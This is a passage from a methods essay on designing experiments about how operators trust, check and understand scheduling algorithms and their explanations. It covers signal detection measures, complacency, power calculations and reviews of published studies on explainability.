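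A statistically significant result is also not enough to establish the intended difference, because a large sample can make a trivial difference significant. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a method that can show whether a difference is negligible, large enough to matter in either direction, or still uncertain. A difference is large enough if the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the smallest difference that would matter. If that is 3 questions on the algorithm test, an interval from 4.9 to 7.1 meets the criterion, while one from 1.0 to 5.0 is inconclusive.

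Choosing Δ is the hard part. When there is no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough people to detect. This is too lenient for a matched pair, because a smaller study would get a wider limit. With 20 people per group, two schedules could differ in comprehensibility by over 0.9 standard deviations, or almost 3 of the 20 questions in the example, and still pass as matched.

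A better limit can be based on the operator's task, using a pilot to measure how repair quality changes with reading scores. If operators who score 3 questions higher typically find one more fault, a difference of 1.5 questions might account for half a fault. That would be acceptable in an experiment designed to detect an effect of three faults, but not an effect of one. The limit is still a judgement, because the relationship in the pilot may partly reflect general ability, so the experimenter should fix it before seeing the scores from the main experiment.

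## Measuring the effect on the operator

Once the matched conditions are ready, operators work with the schedules while the experimenter records what they do. The experimenter needs several measures, because an operator can finish with a good schedule without checking it, or check carefully and still miss a fault.

### The session

Operators first learn to use the chart, the list of due times and the editing tools. They then build several schedules by hand and repair one after a breakdown, which gives a baseline of their unaided skill. They should hear nothing about the algorithm until they have finished, so that the description doesn't affect the baseline.

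The experimenter then describes the algorithm, and the aided trials begin. In each trial, the operator sees a schedule made by the program and either accepts it or objects and corrects it. Some schedules are sound, and others contain a planted fault. Operators should know that the program can make mistakes, but not how often or where. In the online experiment reported in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 participants chose between two routes on a traffic map, one of which was recommended by a supposed AI. They were told that the system was not perfect.

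Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to competing tasks, so the experimenter may want to add a second task, such as answering messages from the factory floor. This isn't essential, because participants in the route experiment followed 46% of the wrong recommendations without a second task or a time limit.

After these trials, a machine breaks down and the operator must repair the current schedule. That schedule should contain no planted fault, because otherwise a poor repair could mean that the operator missed the fault. The workload and trust questions come after the repair, because asking people earlier how carefully they monitor the machine could make them monitor it more carefully. The comprehension tests follow these questions.

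### What each measure reveals

| Measure | What it reveals | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final quality, such as total tardiness | How well the operator and the machine did together | A good proposal scores well even if nobody checked it |
| Faults caught | Whether the operator stops the machine's mistakes | Someone who objects to everything catches them all |
| Needless changes to sound schedules | The cost of too much suspicion | The operator may have a good reason that the experimenter did not consider |
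| Checking, such as which due times the operator opens | Whether the operator looked | Looking is not the same as understanding |
| Time per schedule | How much effort the work takes | Both skilled and careless operators can be fast |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the work felt | People may have forgotten the early trials |

The experimenter can measure final quality by comparing the finished schedule with the machine's proposal and with the best possible schedule. Both comparisons are necessary because the best choice is sometimes to leave the proposal unchanged, as with 1-2-3-4-5 after the three-hour breakdown.

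An operator who makes a needless change to a schedule may not think anything is wrong with it. They may rearrange 3-1-2-4-5 into due-date order, for example, because the people on the factory floor will find that easier to follow. The experimenter should therefore ask operators what fault, if any, they think they have found. Their answers also show whether those who rejected a faulty schedule noticed the actual fault or objected to something else.

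The software can record checking by hiding each due time until the operator clicks on it. An operator who accepts 1-2-3-4-5 after opening only two of the five due times cannot have verified that every job is on time. But the clicks make checking more work, so operators may check less than they would with a printed list.

### Trust ratings and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting its proposals. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that rating scales suit trust but may not capture reliance, while behavioural measures suit reliance but may not capture trust. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low on average.

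Things other than trust also influence reliance. With automation that is always present, these include its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's experience with it (Patton, 2023, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*). A planner who distrusts a program may still accept its schedule because there is no time to build another. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers made them reluctant to approach an expert.

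Trust questionnaires can also include questions about the thing the experiment varies. For a dissertation experiment, Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, asked people to manage a simulated city with the help of a decision aid. The trust questionnaire had five parts, one of which was how understandable the aid seemed. If an experimenter makes an algorithm easier to understand and then reports higher overall trust, part of the increase may come from the understandability score itself. The parts therefore need separate scores. Oduor also measured behaviour by counting how many of the aid's suggestions people carried out.

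Even a count of accepted proposals can mislead, because the operator may have reached the same answer independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point and adds that a measure of reliance should take into account whether the advice was correct. For numerical advice such as a forecast, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the machine's:

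weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A manager who first forecasts 100 sales, sees a machine forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.75. Because the measure accounts for the manager's first forecast, it doesn't count coincidental agreement as influence, but a high weight is desirable only if the advice is good.

Accepting a good proposal is not complacency, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of complacency. If 19 out of 20 schedules are sound, an operator who checks them all thoroughly will accept 19 (95%), while one who checks none will accept all 20 (100%). Telling the two operators apart requires looking at how they handled the faulty schedule and at the record of what they checked.

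### Poor detection or reluctance to object

An operator may accept a faulty schedule because they didn't see the fault, or because they suspected one but decided not to object. Signal detection theory can help separate these two cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. In the scheduling experiment, objecting to a faulty schedule is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm.

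The theory assumes that every schedule gives the operator some evidence that something is wrong. The amount of evidence follows one bell-shaped curve for sound schedules and another, with a higher average, for faulty ones. The operator objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well the operator can tell faulty schedules from sound ones. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with a decision aid, the two curves have the same spread, and *d′* is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Both come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

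*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A *d′* of 0 means the operator cannot tell the schedules apart. A positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means they object readily.

Suppose operators A and B each see 20 faulty and 20 sound schedules:

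| | Faulty schedules rejected | Sound schedules rejected | *d′* | *c* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 16 | 4 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Operator B | 10 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 72.5% |

The two discriminate almost equally well, but B objects far less readily. Anyone who looked only at faults caught would conclude that B was bad at finding them and might send B for training in reading schedules, when it would make more sense to find out why B hesitates to object. Two groups can also perform equally well but have different thresholds. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with an AI do not reveal such a difference in threshold.

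B's reluctance may also be sensible. If only one schedule in ten were faulty and both operators kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, A would still be right 80% of the time, but B would be right 90.5% of the time. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best threshold depends on sensitivity, on how common the signal is, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

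*c* = ln[((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault)] / *d′*

where *p* is the share of faulty schedules. With one faulty schedule in ten and equal costs, the best criterion for A is 1.31. If a missed fault costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is 0.

The formulas for *d′* and *c* don't work when an operator rejects all or none of one type of schedule, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. For every participant, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. The second method would lower *d′* to 1.58 for operator A and 1.47 for B, so the experimenter has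 to use one method throughout and report which.

Signal detection theory cannot show whether an operator read a schedule before accepting it. Suppose operator C is as good as A at judging schedules but accepts half of them unread. C will reject 8 of the 20 faulty schedules and 2 of the 20 sound ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.03 and a *c* of 0.77. C therefore appears worse than A at detecting faults and more reluctant to object, although they differ only in that C left half the schedules unread. The experimenter would need the record of which due times C opened to see this.

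### The dispute over complacency

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. By the usual definition, complacent operators check less often than they should, but many experiments have no standard for how often operators should check. In those experiments, researchers infer complacency from missed faults.

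Moray and Inagaki had objected to this in 2000. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for not detecting signals. An operator with several tasks cannot watch all of them all the time. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some faults, and it would be unfair to call this complacency.

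Whether an operator should check each schedule depends on how often schedules are faulty. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and each fault that gets through causes an hour of extra work. If one schedule in 50 is faulty, a check prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes of extra work, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes, so an operator who accepts schedules unread saves the factory time. If one in ten is faulty, a check prevents an average of 4.8 minutes of extra work, so accepting schedules unread is careless.

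An experimenter can set these costs and pay operators accordingly, which gives a clear standard for how much they should check. But operators also have to estimate how common faults are, and after forty good schedules in a row they may reasonably conclude that faults are rare. A simpler option is to give operators some schedules they believe a colleague made and see whether they check the machine's schedules less. This shows a difference in checking, but not which amount is right.

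*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* avoids a common mistake by assessing responses to correct and incorrect recommendations together. It classifies following both kinds as complacency, following neither as mistrust, and following only the correct ones as healthy monitoring. Participants followed 80% of the correct recommendations and 46% of the incorrect ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a hit, these averages give a *d′* of about 0.94 and a *c* of about 0.37, so participants could partly tell the two apart and leaned towards accepting recommendations. Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies, because a participant who studied the map carefully but misread it would get the same score as one who never looked at it.

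Other researchers measure complacency with a questionnaire on complacency potential, the tendency to rely on automation too much. The route experiment's questionnaire had two parts, one on handing over work when busy and one on neglecting to monitor. Neither part correlated with how often people followed wrong recommendations. The group that received explanations had a lower complacency score (3.17 out of 5, against 3.46) but followed more of the wrong recommendations (a median of 50%, against 25%). Of all participants, 88% said they had not trusted the AI blindly.

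Each person's behaviour score was imprecise because it came from only four wrong recommendations, which weakens the evidence from the lack of correlation. This imprecision is less likely to explain the opposite results for the two groups. A report of such an experiment is clearer if it describes the behaviour (for example, "operators accepted 30% of faulty schedules without opening the due times") and lets readers decide whether to call it complacency.

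### How many faults to plant, and in what order

Measuring precisely how often an operator catches faults requires many faults, but an operator who keeps finding them soon stops expecting the program to be reliable. In the route experiment, 4 of the 19 recommendations were wrong, so each person's score could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If an operator has a 50% chance of catching each fault, the score's standard error is 25 percentage points with four faults and 11 with twenty. But if only 5% of schedules are faulty, twenty faults require 400 schedules, which take almost seven hours to check at a minute each.

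One solution is to split the aided trials into two blocks of schedules. The first might have two faults in 40 schedules, both near the end, and the second twenty faults in 40 schedules. The first block shows what operators do when the program seems reliable. Two faults are too few to measure any one operator well, but 64 operators give 128 chances to catch a fault, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. The second block is for estimating *d′* and *c*. The block with few faults has to come first, because operators who had already seen many faults would still be suspicious.

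Within each block, the experimenter can prepare several random orders and use each equally often in every condition. With a single fixed order, as in the route experiment, the groups are still comparable, but nobody can tell whether people missed a fault because it was hard to see or because it came late, when they were tired. The experimenter can also prepare a sound and a faulty version of each schedule and show each version to half the operators, so that the faulty schedules can't happen to be harder to read.

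Every fault must be one the operator could find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether the person overseeing a system has access to the relevant cues and whether that person can detect them. If the customer for job 4 moves the due time to hour 11 and nobody enters the change, the operator needs some way of learning about it, such as a message from the customer. Otherwise, accepting the schedule is not evidence that the operator checked it poorly.

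The experimenter also has to choose whether to tell operators which schedules were faulty. If operators never find out, those who miss the early faults will think that the program is reliable and may check less, while those who catch them will become more careful. Small initial differences between operators can therefore grow. Telling every operator after each schedule whether it was faulty reduces this effect, but it also trains them to find faults.

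### Main effects, interactions and sample size

With two levels of each comprehensibility property and different operators in each cell, the analysis estimates two main effects and an interaction. In the invented results from the four-way design, the interaction was three faults. The main effect of the algorithm is the average for the simple rule minus the average for the search, or 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 faults. The main effect of the schedule's appearance also happens to be 2.5 faults.

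A regression gives the same figures if the experimenter codes the two levels of each property as −½ and +½ and includes their product. Many programs use 0 and 1 instead. The coefficient for the algorithm is then its effect only at the level of the other property coded as 0. In this example, with the search and the unfamiliar-looking schedules coded as 0, the coefficient would be 4 faults, and someone could easily mistake it for the main effect.

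The number of operators needed depends on the size of the effect, δ, in standard deviations. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists) and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate numbers per cell are

main effect: *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

interaction: *n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Detecting a main effect of half a standard deviation takes about 32 operators per cell, or 128 in total. Detecting an interaction (a difference between differences) of the same size takes about 126 per cell, or 504 in total. The main effect compares two averages, each based on half of the operators. The interaction compares two differences between single cells, so its standard error is twice as large for the same sample size, and detecting it takes about four times as many operators.

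Detecting realistic interactions can take even more participants. If the simple rule helps by half a standard deviation when schedules look unfamiliar and by a quarter when they look familiar, the interaction is a quarter of a standard deviation, and detecting it takes about 500 people per cell. The route experiment was planned for 94 participants, to detect moderate to large effects, and ended with 90. Two groups of 45 give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

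Adjusting for unaided baseline scores can reduce the number of participants needed. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, the experiment needs about 64% as many people, or 21 per cell instead of 32 for the main effect.

The experimenter should choose one main outcome in advance. With six independent measures and no real effects, there is a 26% chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level. Each operator should contribute one score per outcome, or the analysis should account for repeated observations, because forty decisions by one person are not forty independent observations.

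Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. Suppose that detection falls from 95% to 90% in one pair of cells and from 60% to 47% in the other. The drops are 5 and 13 percentage points, but they are nearly equal after conversion to z-scores (0.36 and 0.33). An interaction in percentages may only reflect the limited room for improvement near 100%, so it is worth checking whether it also appears in *d′*.

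### Students or experienced operators

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit in these numbers, and they can learn a simple scheduling rule as well as anyone, so they are a reasonable choice for a first test of algorithm comprehensibility. They are less suitable for testing result comprehensibility, because they have few expectations about Gantt charts that a schedule could violate. Training can teach them that urgent jobs come first, but the experiment then tests a convention they learned half an hour earlier. This was less of a problem in the route experiment, because the task was an everyday one and 92% of participants had a driving licence.

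Researchers can rarely find 128 experienced planners. Those they do find bring established conventions, but also habits from their own software and opinions about it.

If fewer planners are available, the experimenter can describe only one algorithm to each planner and show them both familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking schedules. This avoids asking planners to forget one algorithm before judging another, and it lets the experimenter compare each planner's two scores directly. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 26 planners are enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation from the schedules' appearance. Half the planners should see the familiar-looking schedules first and half the unfamiliar-looking ones, in case the contrast makes the later schedules look stranger. There would still be only 13 planners for each algorithm, too few to detect anything but a very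 large difference between the algorithms.

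## What experiments on transparency and explanation show about each property

Researchers have mostly varied what people learn about an algorithm or which algorithm advises them. They have rarely set out to vary how well a result fits what people expect. The evidence is therefore stronger for algorithm comprehensibility than for result comprehensibility, and several studies may have changed both at once.

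### Identical advice from a simple and a complex algorithm

The experiment by Haubitz and colleagues comes closest to isolating algorithm comprehensibility. It grew out of an equipment manufacturer's tool for stocking spare parts, which planners use in more than 80 country organisations. The manufacturer decided to show planners how the tool worked because it expected this to make them follow the recommendations more closely. Of 450 students the researchers asked, about 94% wanted algorithmic advice for managerial tasks, and about as many wanted to know how the algorithm worked. But in the preliminary bicycle study, students who received an explanation followed the advice less often than those who did not, although the advice was optimal.

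The main experiment had 509 paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of ten products, they saw ten periods of demand and forecast the eleventh. They then received the algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, so the average of the ten periods was the best available forecast. The researchers also trained a neural network that gave the same forecasts. One group learned that the advice was an average. Another received an explanation of the neural network, including the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast. The third learned only that an algorithm had produced the advice.

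| What people learned about the algorithm | Weight of advice | Decisions that ignored the advice | Decisions that adopted it fully | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 23% | 19% | 111.2 units |
| It is a simple average | 36.5% | 42% | 17% | 135.0 units |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 20% | 28% | 106.8 units |

Disclosure reduced the use of advice from the simple algorithm and increased it for the complex one, and both differences were statistically significant. People who knew about the average also made forecasts with 21% more error than people who knew nothing about the algorithm, mainly because they ignored the advice so often. The algorithm's error was 66.2 units, so everyone would have done better on average by copying it.

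Everyone saw the same charts and forecasts, so result comprehensibility cannot explain these differences. The people who did worst had received a one-sentence explanation of an average, so the differences also cannot be explained by the effort of understanding, which Cegarra and Hoc blamed for poor performance in their scheduling experiment.

Haubitz and colleagues think the averaging algorithm disappointed people. They asked both groups that received an explanation to rate the algorithm's complexity for the task from 1 (much too simple) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much too complex). The averaging algorithm scored 3.02 and the neural network 4.55. Below 4, people gave the advice about 15 percentage points less weight for each point lower they rated the complexity. Above 4, the rating had no reliable relationship with the weight. When the analysis accounted for these ratings, which algorithm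 a person had heard about no longer made a significant difference.

This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers could not randomly assign people to find an algorithm too simple. Participants also gave the rating after their final forecasts, so someone who had already ignored the advice could have justified that choice by calling the algorithm too simple.

Haubitz and colleagues added a second experiment for the published version. They told all participants that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which makes an average a sensible forecast. They also replaced the neural network with a linear regression that tested for a trend. The three groups now gave the advice similar weight and had similar final errors. In the working paper, the researchers had concluded that the algorithm's complexity drove the effect of disclosure. They now attribute the effect to whether people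 think the complexity is appropriate.

The second experiment supports that view, but the difference may have disappeared for another reason. People who were told nothing about the algorithm rated their understanding of it at 5.05 out of 7, compared with 3.65 in the first experiment. They knew that demand was constant, so they may have guessed that the algorithm took an average. If so, the explanation gave the other group little new information.

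The advice in both experiments was good, so using it less was always a mistake. In a factory, the same scepticism could be useful, because a planner who learns that a program sorts jobs by due date and ignores their durations has good reason to check its schedules. The experiments would have needed to include some bad forecasts to show whether disclosure makes people more careful or just less willing to take advice. The participants may also have been unusually attentive, since more than half of those who reached the initial comprehension questions were excluded for getting at least one wrong on the first attempt.

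### General rules compared with reasons for each case

An experimenter can also keep the algorithm the same and vary the kind of explanation. Pandeva (2024) did this with a simulated firefighting robot in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The robot searched a burning building and sometimes faced a morally difficult choice, such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first. It calculated how morally sensitive each choice was and handed the decision to the participant if the score exceeded a threshold. The participant could also take over decisions that the robot would otherwise have made.

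Twenty participants received local explanations, which often included a picture of how each feature of the situation contributed to the score. Another twenty received messages that included a general rule. One such rule was that the score was always low enough for the robot to decide when no people were involved and the temperature was close to its threshold.

Pandeva found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation in trust in the robot's ability (p = 0.42), trust in its morality (p = 0.32), satisfaction with the explanations (p = 0.50) or how often people took over the robot's decisions (p = 0.33). She concludes that the two are comparably effective, but the experiment was too small to show this. With 20 people per group, it had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and she did not test for equivalence.

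The contrast between the explanations may also have been weak. The local explanations were already detailed, as Pandeva points out, and the messages with general rules also gave the score for the current case. Some of the rules were awkward too. In one example, the robot handed over a decision because the score was above the threshold, then added that this happened in only 30.77% of similar cases, which was true but made its current behaviour look odd.

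Because both groups received explanations, the study cannot show whether explaining the allocation rules is better than not explaining them. Testing this would require a third group that received no explanations. To measure algorithm comprehensibility, Pandeva could have described new situations and asked participants whether the robot would make each decision itself or hand it over.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger study that included groups without explanations. In it, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants saw each person's age and race, the ratings the two had given each other, and how similar their interests were. They first made a prediction for every couple, then went through the couples again with an AI system's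 predictions and revised their own.

Everyone received the same AI predictions. Some people also saw which variables mattered most to the model overall, some saw which mattered for each couple, and some saw neither. There were six groups, two for each of these conditions. One group in each pair also received outcome feedback, which told them after each final prediction what had actually happened.

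Neither kind of explanation reliably increased the weight people gave to the AI's predictions. Feedback did, and its effect was significantly larger. With roughly 500 people at each level of explanation across the two experiments, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations would probably have been detected, so the null result for explanation is much more informative than the one from Delft.

Outcome feedback lets people judge the system by its record, without explaining the algorithm or making a prediction look more natural. The planners' equivalent would be a report on which of last month's schedules ran without late jobs. A planner could use it to decide how much to rely on a program without understanding the program or its schedules.

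But more trust did not bring a comparable gain in accuracy. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback led some people to overshoot the AI's prediction and others to move away from it. Suppose someone first says 40%, and the AI says 60%. Final answers of 70% and 30% give weights of advice of 1.5 and −0.5. These average 0.5, the same as for a person who goes halfway towards the AI both times, so an average weight can hide very different behaviour. People were also more likely to go against the AI if they had followed it on an earlier couple and ended up further from the truth.

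Ahn and colleagues' review shows that earlier studies of explanations and trust had conflicting results. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no such increase. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people adjust their trust only in a domain they knew something about, and even there, only two of the four explanation formats helped. In Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment, average trust was about the same in every group even though understanding differed. These results don't support a general rule that people rely more on what they understand.

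### Studies that changed several things together

*User trust and understanding of explainable AI* (Branley-Bell, Whitworth and Coventry, 2020) reports a study in which 70 people looked at biopsy results for three patients who might have breast cancer. A different type of model produced each diagnosis: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) or a neural network. Each model had its own kind of picture. Participants saw all three in random order and rated how much they trusted each diagnosis and how well they understood how the system had reached it.

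Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the three models, but trust did. Each model was shown with a different picture, so people may have trusted one more because of how it worked or because its picture looked more scientific. To separate these explanations, one experiment could draw a single model in three ways, and another could show three models in the same format, with the same diagnosis for the same patient. The ratings of understanding are also limited because participants judged their own understanding. A neural network is much harder to follow than a small decision tree, so they may have been rating how well they understood the picture rather than the model.

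For each type of model, half the participants saw a benign result and half a malignant one. People trusted malignant results more and, to a lesser degree, reported understanding them better. Branley-Bell and colleagues suggest that people who hear about a lump may already expect an illness. If so, a result that fits expectations can raise people's ratings of how well they understand the algorithm. An experimenter who relied on such ratings could mistake a change in result comprehensibility for a change in algorithm comprehensibility.

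In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber divided 80 people into four groups. Participants predicted the final grades of five students at Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20, and could revise each prediction after receiving advice. One group received advice from a linear regression, with colours showing which characteristics raised or lowered grades. The other three groups received advice from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One of these groups saw no explanation, one saw which characteristics mattered for the current student, and one saw explanations for three representative students.

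| Source of advice | Model's average error, in grade points | Weight of advice | Error before advice | Error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.64 | 0.59 | 6.48 | 5.12 |
| Random forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 0.42 | 6.32 | 4.51 |
| Random forest, explained for this student | 2.90 | 0.56 | 6.01 | 3.70 |
| Random forest, explained by three examples | 2.90 | 0.55 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

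Burkart and colleagues present as their main finding that people did not use the interpretable model more than the random forest, whether or not the random forest came with explanations. Their figures support this only for the random forest with explanations, because people gave significantly less weight to the unexplained random forest than to any of the other advice.

The linear regression and the random forest differed in their predictions, displays and accuracy, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these differences. Participants were told only their own model's average error, so those who received advice from the less accurate regression could not know that the other groups had a better model. The regression group gave the advice the most weight and had the largest errors. A better comparison would use only students for whom the two models predict the same grade, state the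 same accuracy for both, and test whether participants can predict the model's advice for a new student.

The three random-forest groups are easier to compare because the model and its accuracy stayed the same. Explanations raised the weight of advice from 0.42 to about 0.55. As in Haubitz and colleagues' result for the neural network, people used a complex algorithm more after learning something about it. However, the researchers had told all three groups that random forests are opaque, and only two then received anything to offset that warning.

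Burkart and colleagues report effects of 0.28 and 0.37 standard deviations for the two kinds of explanation. Effects of that size would not normally be significant with 20 people per group, so the researchers appear to have analyzed each group's 100 predictions as if they were independent. This makes the evidence weaker than the p-values indicate.

### An explanation is another output to understand

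Few operators could follow a random forest or a neural network from input to output. They usually see an explanation instead, such as a coloured list of important characteristics. The software generates this explanation too, and the operator may misunderstand it or it may describe the model inaccurately.

LIME, the method behind the explanations for individual students in Burkart and colleagues' experiment, shows how the second problem can arise. To explain the prediction of a complex model *f* for a case *x*, LIME looks for a simple model *g* that behaves similarly for cases close to *x*. It chooses the *g* that minimises

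L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how much the two models disagree, with π_x defining which cases count as close to *x*. The second term, Ω(*g*), measures how complex the simple model is. Making the explanation easier to read can therefore make it less faithful to the model it describes.

Even a faithful local explanation can mislead someone who applies it to other cases. Suppose a learned model predicts no delay for a machine with up to 8 hours of work and 2 hours of delay for each hour of work beyond that. For a machine with 5 hours of work, a correct local explanation is that small changes in workload do not change the predicted delay. A planner who takes this as a general rule and adds 5 hours of work will expect no delay, but the model predicts 4 hours.

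People do tend to generalise in this way. Their confidence is fairly accurate on points that an explanation covers, but they are overconfident when they misread it. Explanations that are very easy to understand are more likely to cause this overconfidence, because they convince people without making their own limits clear. In the route experiment, participants who received explanations also followed more of the wrong recommendations.

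A convincing explanation can also be false. An experimenter can test the effect of false explanations by showing two groups the same proposals, giving one group correct explanations and the other false ones. If both groups report understanding the algorithm equally well, their ratings don't show whether they understand it correctly. Asking them to predict the algorithm's proposals in new cases would be a better test of that.

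The experimenter should score those predictions against both the explanation and the model. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and its explanation matches the model's decision in 80% of new cases. An operator who applies the explanation correctly 90% of the time will predict the model correctly in about 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, if the two kinds of error are independent). That score could look like poor understanding, although most of the error comes from the explanation.

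Ratings of explanations often reflect something other than how the model works. Researchers commonly rank types of model from most to least explainable: linear regression, decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes by a boundary), combinations of models such as random forests, and deep neural networks. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) tested this ranking on about 200 people, mainly recruited as medical students. Half rated explanations from models for predicting heart disease from patient records, and the other half rated those from models for detecting tumours in brain scans.

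In both cases, participants gave their highest ratings to the decision tree and the random forest, and their lowest to the neural network, which came with no explanation of its own. Linear regression did no better than the support vector machine. The random forest contained 100 trees, so nobody could have worked through it by hand as they could a single small tree. Herm and colleagues think it scored well because it also came with a picture of a tree. Participants were probably rating how easy the picture was to understand.

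The ratings did not reflect the models' accuracy either, and the researchers deliberately did not tell participants how accurate the models were. On the brain scans, the decision tree was right 58% of the time and the neural network 89%, while always answering "no tumour" would have been right 55% of the time. In a second experiment, 98 people rated several ways of explaining the neural network's decisions about brain scans and preferred every kind of explanation to none.

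*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares perceived comprehension with a new objective measure. Members of the public and medical students read explanations, as charts or text, of a program that estimates cancer risk. The types of explanation differed in how well people thought they understood them and how much they trusted them, but the study found no evidence that measured comprehension differed. A hospital that chose an explanation by its ratings might therefore gain people's trust without improving their understanding.

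### A survey question that combines the two properties

A badly worded question can fail to distinguish the algorithm from its result, even when participants understand the difference well. *"I Don't Get It, but It Seems Valid!"* (Herm, Wanner, Seubert and Janiesch, 2021), a study of how explainability relates to comprehension, includes such a question in its questionnaire, which was published with the supplementary material. In one scenario, a bakery uses a model to predict how many buns it will sell.

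In the questionnaire *AI for Decision Support System*, participants rate the statement "The presented explanations are good" for several models. They are instructed to consider both the algorithm's "decision logic and its result", but they answer on one seven-point scale, and the *Codebook bakery dataset* lists a single number from 1 to 7.

Suppose three planners answer the same question about a schedule. The first knows the split rule but finds the sequence 3-1-2-4-5 strange, and would rate the logic 7 and the result 1. The second sees 1-2-3-4-5 but doesn't know how the search produced it, and would rate the logic 1 and the result 7. The third finds both the logic and the result moderately clear and would rate each 4. If each planner averages the two ratings, all three answer 4, and nobody can recover these differences from the data.

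Asking the planner two questions would solve the problem. The first could be whether they understand how the program arranges jobs, and the second whether this schedule looks the way they would expect. Both questions are better without the word "explanation", since a planner may like an explanation without understanding the algorithm or the schedule.

Other questions in the same questionnaire separate global from local understanding. One is whether average weekday demand influenced a particular prediction, another is whether temperature is generally more important than rainfall, and a third is how the overall influence of demand differs from its influence on the specific prediction. None of them is about whether the predicted number of buns fits what a baker would expect.

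Herm and colleagues report high comprehension and problem-solving performance for models with added explanations, but participants answered questions only about the model they had chosen as their favourite. People who prefer such models may also be better at answering the questions. Randomly assigning a model to each participant before the test would remove this problem.

### Scheduling tools and language models

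The comparisons of decision trees, regressions and random forests date from a time when explanations were usually charts or lists of weights. Language models can now write explanations in prose and answer an operator's follow-up questions. The earlier results still help in designing experiments, but a preference for pictures of trees is weak evidence of how people will respond to a paragraph of reasons.

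Suppose a planner asks a language model for a schedule and receives 3-1-2-4-5, with the comment that job 3 goes first because it takes longest. The comment may improve result comprehensibility by making the unfamiliar order seem reasonable. Whether it also improves algorithm comprehensibility depends on whether job 3's length really affected its position, since the model can give a plausible reason that doesn't describe how it produced the schedule.

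Changing the input partly tests the stated reason. If job 3 takes 1 hour instead of 4, another job is now the longest, and a program that puts long jobs first should no longer start with job 3. If the model still puts job 3 first, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so the experimenter has to run both versions many times and compare how often job 3 comes first.

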